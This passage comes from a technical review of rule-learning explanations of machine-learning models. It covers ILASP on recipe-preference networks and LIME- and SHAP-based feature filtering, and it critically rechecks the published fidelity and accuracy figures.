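The recipes are the 100 with the most votes on GialloZafferano, an Italian cooking website, excluding sweets and pastries. Each has a category (such as starter or first course), a cost, a difficulty, a preparation time, and scores for how important each ingredient and cooking method is. The researchers grouped the 277 ingredients into 36 classes, such as "dry pasta" and "pork meat", and the classes into 12 broader groups, such as "pasta" and "meat". Scores add up within a class, so a recipe with bacon at 4 and ham at 2 scores 6 for "pork meat".

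Each of 54 people ranked 21 recipes, which form 210 pairs. The survey software could sort only ten items at a time, so people ranked three lists of ten, and any two lists shared three recipes. If someone ranked a pair in opposite orders in two lists, the researchers labelled it "uncertain". If two recipes never appeared in the same list, the researchers inferred the preference from a chain of others. Someone who prefers lasagne to stew and stew to an omelette presumably prefers lasagne to the omelette. If no chain existed, or if chains conflicted, they also labelled the pair "uncertain". On average, 17.44 per cent of a person's pairs have this label, or about 37 of 210.

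Few of these can be direct contradictions. The three lists contain 126 different pairs, and only nine occur twice, so nobody can directly contradict themselves on more than nine pairs. At least 27 of the average person's 37 uncertain pairs must be recipes that the person never ranked in the same list. The person may clearly prefer one of the two, but the survey did not reveal it. The network nevertheless learns "uncertain" as a third answer, and ILASP then has to reproduce it as an exact tie. The public *Italian gastronomic recipes dataset* (2022) describes the label as "indifference" in some places and as uncertainty in others.

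The researchers trained one network per person, with two hidden layers of 64 units, on 157 of the pairs and tested it on the other 53. The networks' average accuracy was 82.72 per cent, compared with 76.54 per cent for support vector machines and 73.63 per cent for a method that copies the labels of the most similar training cases. Because ILASP is slow, they continued with only the ten people whose networks were most accurate.

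Two features of this set-up make the networks harder to describe. First, each network is trained and tested on pairs from the same 21 recipes, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how it treats the rest of the collection, which the ILASP experiments also draw on. Second, the networks receive all 36 ingredient classes, whereas ILASP receives only the 12 broader groups, to keep its search manageable. If someone loves cheese and hates yogurt, a network can treat the two differently, but ILASP's facts class both as dairy, so no program can recover the distinction.

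### A learned program in plain words

Fossemò and colleagues print this program in the 2022 article, here with its lines in order of priority:

```
:~ category(3), value(boiling, V). [-V@5, V]
:~ value(oven, V).                 [-1@4, V]
:~ value(steaming, V).             [-1@3, V]
:~ value(meat, V).                 [V@2, V]
:~ value(prepTime, V).             [-V@1, V]
```

The weak constraints can be read as an ordered list of preferences. Boiled first courses rank highest, and more boiling is better. If two dishes tie, the preference goes to the one from the oven, then the steamed one, then the one with less meat. If they are still tied, the dish that needs more preparation time ranks higher.

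The researchers write in their summary that this person "does not like meat", but the program applies that preference only between dishes that tie on boiling, oven and steaming. It therefore ranks spaghetti carbonara, a boiled first course with cured pork, above every vegetarian second course. Readers may miss this in a list of likes and dislikes.

The lines for the oven and for steaming also depend on the format of the facts. Their weight is −1 rather than −V, so any use of the method counts equally. They distinguish dishes only if the facts for each dish omit the methods it doesn't use. The encoding printed in 2026 gives every recipe a value for every feature, including zeros, so each of the two lines would add the same weight to every dish and have no effect.

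### What a fidelity of 70 per cent means

Two scores are common for programs with three possible labels. One is agreement, the share of labels that match, as for the loan program. The other is the average accuracy over three yes-or-no questions about each pair ("first preferred?", "second preferred?", "uncertain?").

The second score is higher. Suppose the network outputs "first preferred" and the program outputs "second preferred". The program is wrong on the first two questions but right on the third, since both answer no to "uncertain?". Every disagreement therefore costs only two questions out of three:

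averaged accuracy = 1 − (2/3) × (share of pairs with different labels)

A score of 70 per cent then means that the program agrees with the network on 55 per cent of the pairs. A program that agreed on only a third of them would score 56 per cent.

Fossemò and colleagues (2026) give no formula for fidelity, but they remark that accuracy takes account of "true negatives", which exist only under the second method. Their results are firmer evidence for that method. Ten people with 105 test pairs each make 1,050 pairs, so plain agreement must be a whole number of 1,050ths. Of the 21 fidelity figures in the global experiments, 13 are not. The highest, 73.65 per cent, would be 773.3 pairs. But all 21 match a whole number of 1,575ths after rounding, as averaged accuracies must, because each disagreement lowers the average by two thirds of a 1,050th.

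The global fidelities of 65 to 74 per cent therefore correspond to plain agreement of 47 to 60 per cent. By comparison, a program that always answers "first preferred" would agree on 41 per cent of pairs and have a fidelity of 61 per cent, if the networks give the three labels about as often as the people's rankings do.

The networks' accuracy of 82.72 per cent is probably plain accuracy. In the 2022 results, accuracy and recall (the share of each class that a model finds) are identical to two decimal places for both of the other classifiers, as they would be if accuracy were plain and recall were averaged with each class weighted by its size. If so, comparing this figure directly with ILASP's fidelity would make ILASP look better than it should.

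### Describing whole networks

In the global experiments, ILASP learned from 45, 105 or 190 pairs labelled by a network, and its programs could have up to five priority levels. With all the available features, fidelity was 66.6 per cent for 45 pairs, 71.6 per cent for 105 and 65.0 per cent for 190. The average run for one person took 72 seconds with 45 pairs, 6,102 seconds with 105 and 22,211 seconds (more than six hours) with 190.

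The time increased 84-fold over the first 60 additional pairs but less than fourfold over the next 85, so the growth was steep but not steadily exponential, although Fossemò and colleagues call it exponential. With 105 and 190 pairs, the programs contained five constraints on average, which was the limit they describe. The limit therefore probably determined the programs' length, and a higher one might have produced longer programs but taken even more time. In preliminary tests, raising the limit from one to five increased fidelity by about 11 to 13 per cent, while precision and recall generally fell.

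Surprisingly, fidelity falls when ILASP has more examples. The researchers found that the 190-pair sample resembled the networks' training data less than the 105-pair sample did. A network may respond less consistently to unfamiliar recipes, which would make its labels harder to describe. The researchers consider the difference between the samples a coincidence.

The sample sizes suggest why such a coincidence could matter. Ten recipes form 45 pairs, 15 form 105, and 20 form 190. Fossemò and colleagues say in their 2022 article that they sampled recipes and built the pairs from them, with no recipe in both the training and test sets. If they did the same in 2026, the largest training set contains only 20 recipes and the test set only 15. A few unusual dishes could then shift the result by several points, so a difference of one or two points between methods deserves little weight.

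### Two ways to use principal component analysis

To shorten the runs, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising many features with a few. The first component is the weighted sum of the features that varies most across the data. The second is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

If two features, meat and stewing, are each rescaled to have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.6, the first component is (meat + stewing)/√2, with variance 1.6. The second is (meat − stewing)/√2, with variance 0.4. The first component retains 80 per cent of the variance, so it summarises the recipes fairly well.

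The summary may still be useless for explaining a preference. If someone likes meat and dislikes stewed food to the same degree, their preferences depend entirely on the second component, which the summary leaves out. PCA is computed from the variation among recipes, without the network's outputs, so it can discard the information that determines those outputs.

In *indirect* PCA, the researchers use the components only to choose features. For each of the first n components, they keep the features whose absolute weights are at least two standard deviations above the average. This leaves 15 of the 48 features with eight components, and 34 with 17 components. ILASP then learns from these features as usual, and its programs still refer to things like vegetables and stewing. But the first eight components cover only 49 per cent of the variance, and a program can't use any feature that this step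 removed.

In *direct* PCA, ILASP learns over the components themselves. A typical program is a single line:

```
:~ value(pc0, V). [V@1, V]
```

The weak constraint ranks the recipe with the lower value on the first component higher. Because a component combines all the features, the constraint has to be translated back into features to be understood. The researchers do this by listing the features with the largest weights on that component.

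The table compares learning without PCA, with indirect PCA (eight components) and with direct PCA (ten components). "Match with ratings" compares the programs with people's stated tastes, using a method explained below.

| Training pairs | Method | Fidelity | Plain agreement | Seconds | Constraints | Match with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | No PCA | 66.6% | 50% | 72 | 3.5 | 58.8% |
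| 45 | Indirect | 68.2% | 52% | 64 | 3.8 | 71.0% |
| 45 | Direct | 70.2% | 55% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 57.6% |
| 105 | No PCA | 71.6% | 57% | 6,102 | 5.0 | 57.9% |
| 105 | Indirect | 73.7% | 60% | 971 | 4.9 | 61.0% |
| 105 | Direct | 72.4% | 59% | 13 | 1.6 | 57.2% |
| 190 | No PCA | 65.0% | 47% | 22,211 | 5.0 | 65.8% |
| 190 | Indirect | 65.8% | 49% | 6,802 | 5.0 | 63.6% |
| 190 | Direct | 69.3% | 54% | 25 | 1.8 | 59.5% |

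Indirect PCA cuts running time by up to five sixths without lowering fidelity, and the programs stay about as long. Its gains in fidelity are too small to be meaningful. Only direct PCA makes the search really fast, and its running time grows roughly in line with the number of pairs. Its lead over indirect PCA in fidelity varies. On 190 pairs in 2022, direct PCA reached 72.1 per cent in 8 seconds, while indirect PCA reached 62.7 per cent in 7,123 seconds. In the 2026 results, the gap is less than four points, and indirect PCA is slightly ahead with 105 pairs.

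Fossemò and colleagues attribute the speed of direct PCA to its uncorrelated components, which give ILASP a simpler space to search. The networks' design may also favour direct PCA, because their inputs are 17 principal components per recipe rather than the original features. A rule about a component may therefore be closer to what the network responds to than a rule about meat.

Still, the fidelity of direct PCA measures how well the program over components matches the network, not how well the explanation people would read does. In the example with meat and stewing, the line above becomes "dislikes meat and stewing". But the program compares sums, so it can prefer a dish with more meat if that dish has much less stewing. When each component has dozens of features, dropping the small weights changes the program further. The researchers don't report how often the translated version agrees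 with the network.

### Comparing programs with stated tastes

Besides ranking recipes, people rated each kind of ingredient and cooking method from 1 to 10, answering questions such as "Do you like recipes where there is meat?" Fossemò and colleagues build a twin of each learned program, with the same features but with weights and levels taken from the person's ratings. A rating r below 5 becomes a penalty at level 5 − r, and a rating of 5 or more becomes a reward at level r − 4. (They aim for levels 1 to 5, but this formula gives level 6 for a rating of 10.) The score is how often the program and its twin give the same label.

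Suppose a learned program has a single line, which penalises browning. If the person rated browning 3, the twin also penalises it, and the program and the twin agree on every pair of dishes. If the person rated it 7, the twin rewards browning, and the two disagree on every pair that differs in browning.

The score can therefore detect preferences with the wrong sign or priority, but not a poor choice of features, since the twin always has the same ones. The program about browning would score 100 per cent for anyone who mildly dislikes browning, even if browning never affects their choices. The score also doesn't involve the person's ranking of recipes.

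The results are worse than they look. They are also whole multiples of 1/1,575, so the same conversion applies. Without PCA, the programs agreed with their twins on 38, 37 and 49 per cent of pairs for the three sample sizes. Two unrelated rankings with few ties would agree on about half. The best result in any configuration is 56 per cent, for indirect PCA with eight components and 45 pairs. Direct PCA with ten components stays between 36 and 39 per cent. These figures don't support the claim by Fossemò and colleagues that indirect PCA yields a theory that "aligns closely with the true user preferences".

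When a score is low, people's choices may not match their ingredient ratings, the network may have learned those choices badly, or ILASP may have described the network badly. The score alone doesn't show which. Asking people about the programs would help, and *Italian gastronomic recipes dataset* includes answers to a follow-up survey built from the learned programs. The 2026 article doesn't report the survey's results.

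### Learning from people's choices instead

ILASP can also learn from the person's own labels for the 157 training pairs, without the network. With indirect PCA and eight components, the programs were 77.5 per cent accurate on the other 53 pairs, but the average run took 155,306 seconds, or about 43 hours. Direct PCA took between 6 and 59 seconds and reached 71 to 72 per cent. In 2022, however, direct PCA with 20 components was slightly more accurate than indirect PCA, at 74.9 per cent against 73.5.

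Differences in testing may explain why people's tastes appear easier to describe than networks trained on them, for which no global program in 2026 had a fidelity above 74 per cent. When ILASP learns from people's choices, the test pairs consist of recipes that also occur in the training pairs, and many test labels follow from training labels by the chaining that the researchers used to create them. When ILASP learns from a network, the test recipes are probably new.

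ILASP's accuracy is also hard to compare with the networks'. If its 77.5 per cent is an averaged accuracy like the others, it corresponds to plain accuracy of about 66 per cent, well below the networks' 82.7. However, the networks' figure is an average over everybody, while ILASP's covers only the ten selected people. Someone who mainly wants to understand a person's taste may accept lower accuracy and do without the network, but an auditor of a recommendation system has to examine the network because it makes the recommendations.

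### Explaining one comparison at a time

For local explanations, Fossemò and colleagues drew 100 pairs of recipes per person as queries. They made 45, 105 or 190 copies of each pair, added Gaussian noise to the features of both recipes, and had the network label the copies. ILASP then learned a separate program for each query. LIME, a method for scoring features, also uses perturbed copies of an input.

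The standard deviation of the noise determines how local the explanation is. Since the features are standardised, noise of 1 is as large as the typical differences between recipes, and the copies hardly count as neighbours. These are the results for 105 copies and indirect PCA with eight components, with plain agreement converted on the assumption that the fidelity formula is the same:

| Noise | Fidelity | Plain agreement | Seconds per query | Constraints |
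|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.8% | 49% | 960 | 2.57 |
| 0.1 | 86.1% | 79% | 192 | 1.43 |
| 0.01 | 96.8% | 95% | 4.5 | 1.06 |
| 0.001 | 98.1% | 97% | 3.9 | 1.00 |

The 98 per cent in the last row is the highest fidelity the article reports for 105 copies, and also the least informative. At this noise level, the copies are almost identical to the query, and more than 90 per cent of them can have the same label. Suppose the network prefers a beef stew to a ham omelette in all 105 copies. The stew has more meat, so the program "prefer more meat" gets every copy right. So does "prefer more stewing" and, if the omelette contains more egg, "prefer less egg". When two dishes clearly differ in ten features, ten one-line programs fit perfectly, and ILASP may return any of them.

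High fidelity here mainly shows that the network's output rarely changes over tiny distances. It doesn't show that the program identifies the feature that made the network prefer the stew. The problem is worse because each program is tested only on the query itself, at the centre of the copies. The match with people's ratings is also lower at noise 0.001 than at 0.1 (58.1 per cent against 64.1), as one might expect if ILASP often picks an arbitrary feature.

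The results exclude the 5 to 10 per cent of queries for which ILASP returned an empty program, because the researchers thought it unclear how to test an empty theory. These cases arose when 90 to 95 per cent of the copies had the label "uncertain". But an empty program makes every pair a tie, which counts as "uncertain", so it can be tested and would probably be right for most of these queries. It offers no explanation, however, and if we count the empty programs as failures, the 97 per cent agreement at the smallest noise falls to between 87 and 92 per cent.

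Leaving them out also means the figure applies almost entirely to queries where the network has a clear preference. The reported recall of 68 per cent at noise 0.001 fits this, since a program set that is nearly always right on both preferences and almost never right on "uncertain" would have an average recall of about two thirds.

Noise of 0.1 gives more meaningful results, and Fossemò and colleagues chose it for their remaining local tests. Fidelity was 79.9 per cent without PCA, 86.1 per cent with eight components and 94.2 per cent with 17. The researchers suggest that local programs need few features and that indirect PCA helps by removing minor ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because using 17 components removed fewer features than using eight but gave higher fidelity.

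Learning many local programs also takes a long time. With 190 copies and noise of 0.1, each query took about 402 seconds, so explaining 105 comparisons one by one would take 42,170 seconds. One global program took 6,802 seconds and applies to all of them.

The penalties in the local experiments appear to have the opposite of their intended effect. The researchers want ILASP to prioritize copies close to the query, as a local explanation should. But according to the article, they set the penalty of each ordering example to its distance from the query. ILASP incurs the penalty when it misses an example, so missing a copy at distance 6 adds three times the penalty of missing one at distance 2. When ILASP can't cover both, it misses the nearer one. The documentation of their code, *ILASP as post-hoc method in a preference system*, confirms that the distances are used in ILASP's training but mentions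 no step that reverses them.

If the code follows the article, the effect may still be small. A copy's distance from the query is the sum of the distances for its two recipes. With independent noise on 15 numerical features, this sum averages about 7.6 times the noise level, with a standard deviation of about 1. Few copies are therefore even twice as far away as others. A penalty that decreases with distance would match the stated aim, and rerunning the local experiments with it would show how many programs change.

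## Feature attributions as input to rule learning

In the recipe experiments, indirect PCA shortened ILASP's search by discarding features, but it selected which ones to discard without using the network's outputs. *Feature attributions* score how much each feature contributed to one prediction, so they take the outputs into account. Several groups have computed attributions and then given a rule learner only the highest-scoring features. The learner then has fewer rules to search through, and features that the model doesn't use should stay out of the program.

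### LIME and SHAP

Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. To explain a model f's prediction for an input x, LIME fits a linear model to f in the neighbourhood of x:

1. Make many altered copies z of x by changing features at random.
2. Run f on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight π(z) that shrinks with its distance from x.
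4. Fit a linear model g that uses at most K features.

The last step looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where the sum runs over the copies and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, here zero up to K features and infinite beyond that. The coefficients of g are the attributions.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, applies a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction for x and a baseline. Let F be the set of all features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S have their values from x and the others take values from reference cases. The attribution of feature i is its *Shapley value*:

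φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't contain i. In other words, switch the features to their values from x one at a time in random order, and φᵢ is the average change in the output when i's turn comes.

Take John again, with $40,000 and a credit score of 599. The loan network rejects anyone for whom balance + 200 × score is under 184,000. Count a rejection as 1 and an acceptance as 0, and compare John with one reference applicant at a time:

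| Features with John's values | Reference: $80,000 and 750 | Reference: $60,000 and 700 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Balance | 0 | 1 |
| Score | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With the first reference, both of John's values are needed to cause a rejection, while with the second, either is enough. The Shapley values are ½ for the balance and ½ for the score in both cases, so the attributions are the same for "and" as for "or". A logic program needs one rule with two conditions for "and", but two rules with one condition each for "or".

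An attribution score of ½ also doesn't show how large a balance John would need, or which other applicants the same explanation fits. A rule learner can determine both by comparing many cases.

### LIME-FOLD

Shakerin and Gupta (2019), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, combine LIME with FOLD, the learner of default rules with exceptions. LIME works for any classifier, neural networks included, but all their tests explain XGBoost models, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. The procedure has five steps:

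1. Sort numerical features into intervals, split categories into yes-or-no features, and train XGBoost.
2. Label each case with the class that XGBoost predicts for it.
3. Run LIME on each case and keep the top features.
4. Turn these features into facts and drop the rest.
5. Run FOLD on all the reduced cases together.

If patient 135 has a blood pressure of 130, which falls in the interval with index 2, the fact is `blood_pressure(135,2)`. If LIME doesn't list blood pressure for this patient, there is no such fact. If LIME lists a value that the patient does not have, the fact gets a minus sign. For example, `-thal(135,3)` means that the patient's thallium test result was not 3 (normal). The minus sign is *classical negation*, which, unlike `not`, asserts that something is false. The method also keeps features that count against the class, because FOLD can use them for exceptions.

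For a heart-disease dataset, LIME-FOLD learned six rules and one exception, compared with 18 rules for Aleph. Two of the rules and the exception are:

```
heart_disease(A) :- chest_pain(A,4), -thal(A,3).
heart_disease(A) :- chest_pain(A,4), sex(A,1), not ab0(A).
ab0(A) :- major_vessels(A,3).
```

Asymptomatic chest pain (type 4) together with an abnormal thallium test leads to a prediction of heart disease. Chest pain of this type also leads to this prediction for patients of sex 1, unless an X-ray test shows three coloured major vessels. In another of the six rules, three coloured vessels count *towards* heart disease when combined with high cholesterol and a flat slope on the exercise test. A list of attributions could not represent this reversal.

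However, the filter changes what the rules mean. In the reduced data, `not ab0(A)` also holds for a patient with three coloured vessels if LIME left the vessels out of that patient's explanation. But if a doctor applies the program to the patient's complete record, the exception does cover the patient.

Shakerin and Gupta tested three combinations on ten small datasets from the UCI repository, a standard public collection. These are some of the accuracies:

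| Dataset | Aleph | Aleph with LIME | LIME-FOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Credit | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Autism | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Kidney disease | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sonar | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Average of all ten | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Adding LIME to Aleph gained about two percentage points on average, and replacing Aleph with FOLD gained another three. The experiments did not include FOLD without LIME, so how much LIME contributes to LIME-FOLD is unclear.

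It is also unclear what the accuracies measure. The printed algorithm uses XGBoost's predictions as labels. If the tests followed it, the two right-hand columns show fidelity to XGBoost and can't be compared with the figures for plain Aleph, which show accuracy on the true classes. Shakerin and Gupta also appear to have transformed each dataset before splitting it for testing. If so, LIME selected the facts for the test cases too, using the model being explained. They don't report XGBoost's own accuracy, which would have helped to clarify what the columns measure.

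The gain in brevity is clearer. LIME-FOLD's programs had fewer rules than Aleph's on eight of the ten datasets. *Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) gives a larger example, predicting who earns more than $50,000, for which Aleph learned nearly 130 rules and LIME-FOLD learned six.

### SHAP-FOLD and its successors

FOLD adds conditions to a rule one at a time, so an early bad choice can lead to a poor rule. *Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2019) presents SHAP-FOLD, which replaces LIME with SHAP and chooses all the conditions of a rule at once. It uses high-utility itemset mining, a method retailers use to find products that earn high profits together, with feature values as the products and their attributions as the profits. The utility of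 a set of values is the sum of their attributions over all cases that contain the whole set.

Suppose two rejected applicants each have a low balance and a low score. The attributions of these two features are 0.5 and 0.3 for the first applicant and 0.4 and 0.4 for the second. A third rejected applicant has a high debt, with an attribution of 0.9. The set {low balance, low score} has a utility of 1.6, while {low balance} and {high debt} have 0.9 each. SHAP-FOLD therefore starts with a rule that requires a low balance and a low score. If the rule also covers many accepted applicants, SHAP-FOLD learns exceptions to it, as FOLD does.

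Utility favours longer rules because every extra condition that the same cases share adds to the total. If either a low balance or a low score is enough for rejection, but most rejected applicants have both, SHAP-FOLD may begin with a rule that requires both. It must then add rules for applicants with only one problem, and these make the first rule redundant.

On a chess dataset of 3,196 positions, SHAP-FOLD found three rules in 8 seconds and Aleph found 283 in 836 seconds, both with an accuracy of 0.95. Switching from LIME to SHAP seems to have made little difference to accuracy. On the six datasets that appear under the same names in both articles, LIME-FOLD and SHAP-FOLD both average 0.907. The speed comparisons are rough, because Aleph's running times on five of these datasets are only about a tenth to a fifth as long in the second article as in the first, even though its accuracies on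 all six are identical.

SHAP-FOLD is fast partly because it explains tree-based models. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every combination of features, but Shakerin and Gupta use TreeExplainer, a shortcut that works only for trees. A neural network would need slower or approximate methods. *A Clustering and Demotion Based Algorithm for Inductive Learning of Default Theories* (2021) avoids both Shapley values and the search for high-utility sets, citing the computation they require. Its system, Kmeans-FOLD, clusters similar cases instead. It doesn't use a trained model, so its rules describe the data. Later learners in the family, such as FOLD-R++, also learn directly from data.

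### LIME-Aleph and relations in images

The FOLD methods produce rules about columns in a table. In *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP*, Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2018) wanted rules about how the parts of an image relate to each other. LIME divides an image into *superpixels*, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It switches off a patch by painting it in its average colour, then highlights the patches with the largest coefficients.

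Highlighting is often ambiguous. *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming* (Rabold, 2023) gives the example of a bicycle with both wheels highlighted. The highlighting doesn't show whether the network needs both wheels to classify the image as a bicycle or whether one is enough. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives another example: highlighted windows don't distinguish a tower, with windows above each other, from a bungalow, with windows side by side. A highlighted eye also doesn't show whether it matters that the eye is wide open.

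LIME-Aleph explains the classification of a single image with a relational rule. In the version that Rabold describes, the program works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches and record each patch's colour and size as facts. A person can add names and relations.
2. Use LIME's coefficients to select the important patches, and compute which of these are left of or above which others.
3. Switch off patches at random to create many variants of the image, and run the network on each.
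4. Make a variant a positive example if the network still assigns the original class, and a negative example otherwise.
5. Give Aleph the facts about the patches that are still visible in each variant. A relation remains only if both of its patches do.

Because of the fifth step, the fact that the front wheel is left of the back wheel disappears exactly when one of the wheels does. A rule that requires this arrangement therefore covers the same variants as a rule that requires both wheels, so Aleph can't distinguish a network that relies on the arrangement from one that relies only on the presence of both wheels. Telling them apart would require variants with both wheels present but in different positions. The group later changed the relations between parts as well, in simple pictures of blocks, and learned rules for a single relation and then for towers.

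The vocabulary of the rules is a second difficulty. Without human labels, the rules for a picture of a goldfish referred to colours such as olive and saddle brown, and to patches identified only by number. According to Flügel and Mossakowski, the original LIME-Aleph relied on predefined visual attributes, and a later version extracts them automatically. The problem is smaller if the network's inputs are already relations, as in the deep relational machines that Vig and Bain explain symbolically, because an attribution can then score a relation directly.

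### LearnAD: a trained model as feature selector

*LearnAD* (Andrews, Ahmadi-Abhari and colleagues, 2026) uses trained models to choose features for FastLAS. The data are brain scans of 304 people, half with Alzheimer's disease. Each scan gives the strengths of connections between 84 brain regions, and filtering out unreliable connections leaves about 1,000. FastLAS could not search for rules over that many, so a decision tree, a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote) or a graph neural network first selects a handful.

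For the tree and the forest, the selector keeps the connections that do most to separate the two groups across the whole model. For the graph network, a tool called GNNExplainer lists the ten connections that matter most to the prediction for each scan, and the selector keeps the four that it lists most often. FastLAS then learns rules that compare these connections with constants. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

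| Selector | Connections kept | Selector's model, all connections | Same type of model, kept connections | FastLAS rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 3 | 58.6 | 63.9 | 65.7 |
| Random forest | 6 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 65.7 |
| Graph network | 4 | 68.9 | not tested | 63.0 |

The best program had 23 atoms on average, compared with 251 for the decision tree and 797 for the forest. The rules were also fairly stable. The connection between the left temporal pole and the left hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, appeared with every random seed.

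The rules are good evidence about Alzheimer's disease but weak evidence about the networks, because FastLAS learns from the patients' diagnoses rather than the models' outputs. Andrews and colleagues argue that simple rules can capture most of the graph network's predictive signal, since their accuracies differ by only six points. Guessing would be right half the time, so the rules keep about two thirds of the network's advantage over guessing, though not necessarily for the same patients. Two classifiers with accuracies of 68.9 and 63.0 per cent could agree on anything from 32 to 94 per cent of cases.

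### Exclusive-or

Filtering by attribution makes sense only if attributions identify the features that a model uses. A simple model for which they can fail is exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two features is true. Suppose LIME explains the input with x1 true and x2 false, and gives equal weight to all four combinations:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
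| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average output is ½ whether x1 is true or false, so the best linear fit gives x1 a coefficient of zero. The same goes for x2. LIME's linear model is therefore the constant ½, although the output depends only on these two features. If the data contain 18 other features that the classifier ignores, their coefficients are also zero, apart from random variation in the sample. The two features with the highest scores will then be x1 and x2 about once in 190 attempts.

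Giving nearby copies more weight helps. If each flipped feature halves a copy's weight, both coefficients have a size of ⅓ and stand out. But the standard LIME software for tables widens the neighbourhood as the number of features grows. With 20 yes-or-no features, one flip lowers the weight by only about 4 per cent. The coefficients then shrink to 0.02, hardly more than the typical random error of 0.014 with 5,000 copies.

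SHAP does better here. If the reference cases are spread evenly over the four combinations, v is ½ when neither or only one of the two features is fixed, and 1 when both are. Each of the two features gets a Shapley value of ¼, and features the model ignores get zero.

The choice of rule learner matters too. FOLD has the same weakness as LIME, because no single condition improves a rule for exclusive-or. SHAP-FOLD chooses both conditions together and can find the two correct rules. ILASP can also find them because it searches whole programs, but only if the filter has kept both features.

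### Misleading attributions

LIME's explanations can be misleading by accident, as with exclusive-or, but a model's owner can also make them misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that use race to decide real cases and a harmless feature to decide randomly altered copies of them. A second classifier can recognise the copies because they often look unlike any real person. LIME then ranks the harmless feature first, though SHAP was somewhat harder to fool.

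Defenders of attribution methods have responded by making the perturbed inputs more realistic or by trying to detect models built to fool these methods. In *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Zachariah Carmichael and Walter Scheirer (2023) detect such models by their unusual outputs on perturbed inputs.

A rule learner may reveal the deception, depending on where its labels come from. LIME-FOLD's labels are the classifier's predictions for real cases, so they still depend on race. If LIME has removed race from the facts, FOLD has to reproduce these labels from harmless features, and fidelity will be poor unless some of those features correlate with race. LIME-Aleph takes its labels from perturbed copies, so a similar trick with images could produce a rule that fits every example but misdescribes how the network treats real images.

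Shapley values can mislead even when nobody intends it and the computation is exact. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed this in *On the Failings of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2024). For a small example of the problem, take a model that outputs 1 whenever x1 is true. If x1 is false, it outputs 0 when x2 is true and 4 when x2 is false. Suppose both features are true, and all four combinations are equally likely as references. The output is 1 because x1 is true, and changing x2 makes no difference. But v is 1.5 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 0.5 with x2 fixed, and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley value of x1 is

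½ (1 − 1.5) + ½ (1 − 0.5) = 0

while that of x2 is −½. A filter that keeps one feature would keep x2 and drop x1.

A fair defence of SHAP is that Shapley values measure changes in expected output, and learning that x2 is true does lower the expected output from 1.5 to 0.5. But this doesn't help anyone who uses SHAP to decide which features a program needs.

Another reply is to keep Shapley's formula and change v. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva did this in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025), with a new definition that avoids the known failures. In the example, we could define v as the share of completions on which the output remains 1. The Shapley values are then ½ for x1 and 0 for x2, which are the right values for choosing features.

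Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently rich classes of models, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small change in a feature would alter the output. For example, relative to a reference applicant who has $80,000 and a score of 700, John's balance has a Shapley value of 1 and his score has a value of 0, yet raising his score to 720 would get him the loan. The researchers recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on many relevant inputs to answer it. A rule learner that collects labels from the model already does something similar.

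In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Eric Günther and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could be computing. They proved that SHAP explanations are not informative if all we know about the model is that it is a decision tree, though stronger assumptions can make them informative. Their result suggests that the tree models in the FOLD experiments are not an easy case for SHAP, even though Shapley values are quick to compute for trees.

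### What the filter removes

Even accurate attributions may be a poor guide to which features a program can omit. Suppose a model outputs yes if at least seven of twelve features are true, so all twelve matter equally. If a filter keeps only three, no program using them can agree with the model on more than 67 per cent of evenly distributed inputs, while always answering no gives 61 per cent. More encouragingly, Andrews and colleagues found that a forest restricted to six connections predicted diagnoses as accurately as one with about 1,000, though a program might need other connections to reproduce the full forest's individual decisions.

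Filters that keep different features for different cases create another problem, because the presence of a fact can reveal the prediction. Suppose two applicants both have a score of 600, but one has a balance of $60,000 and is rejected, while the other has $150,000 and is accepted. If the filter keeps only the low score for the first and only the high balance for the second, the rule "reject if the score is low" fits the filtered data perfectly, because the second applicant's score is missing. On complete records, the rule wrongly rejects the second applicant. Researchers should therefore test programs learned from filtered data on complete inputs.

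### From local scores to a global program

LIME-FOLD starts from local attributions, but its output is meant to describe the whole model. Pooling attributions across cases favours features that matter in many cases. For example, if GNNExplainer listed a connection for only 5 per cent of patients, a selector that keeps the four most frequent connections would probably drop it, even if that connection decided the outcome for those patients. LIME-FOLD is less prone to this because it filters each case separately, so an unusual case can keep its unusual features.

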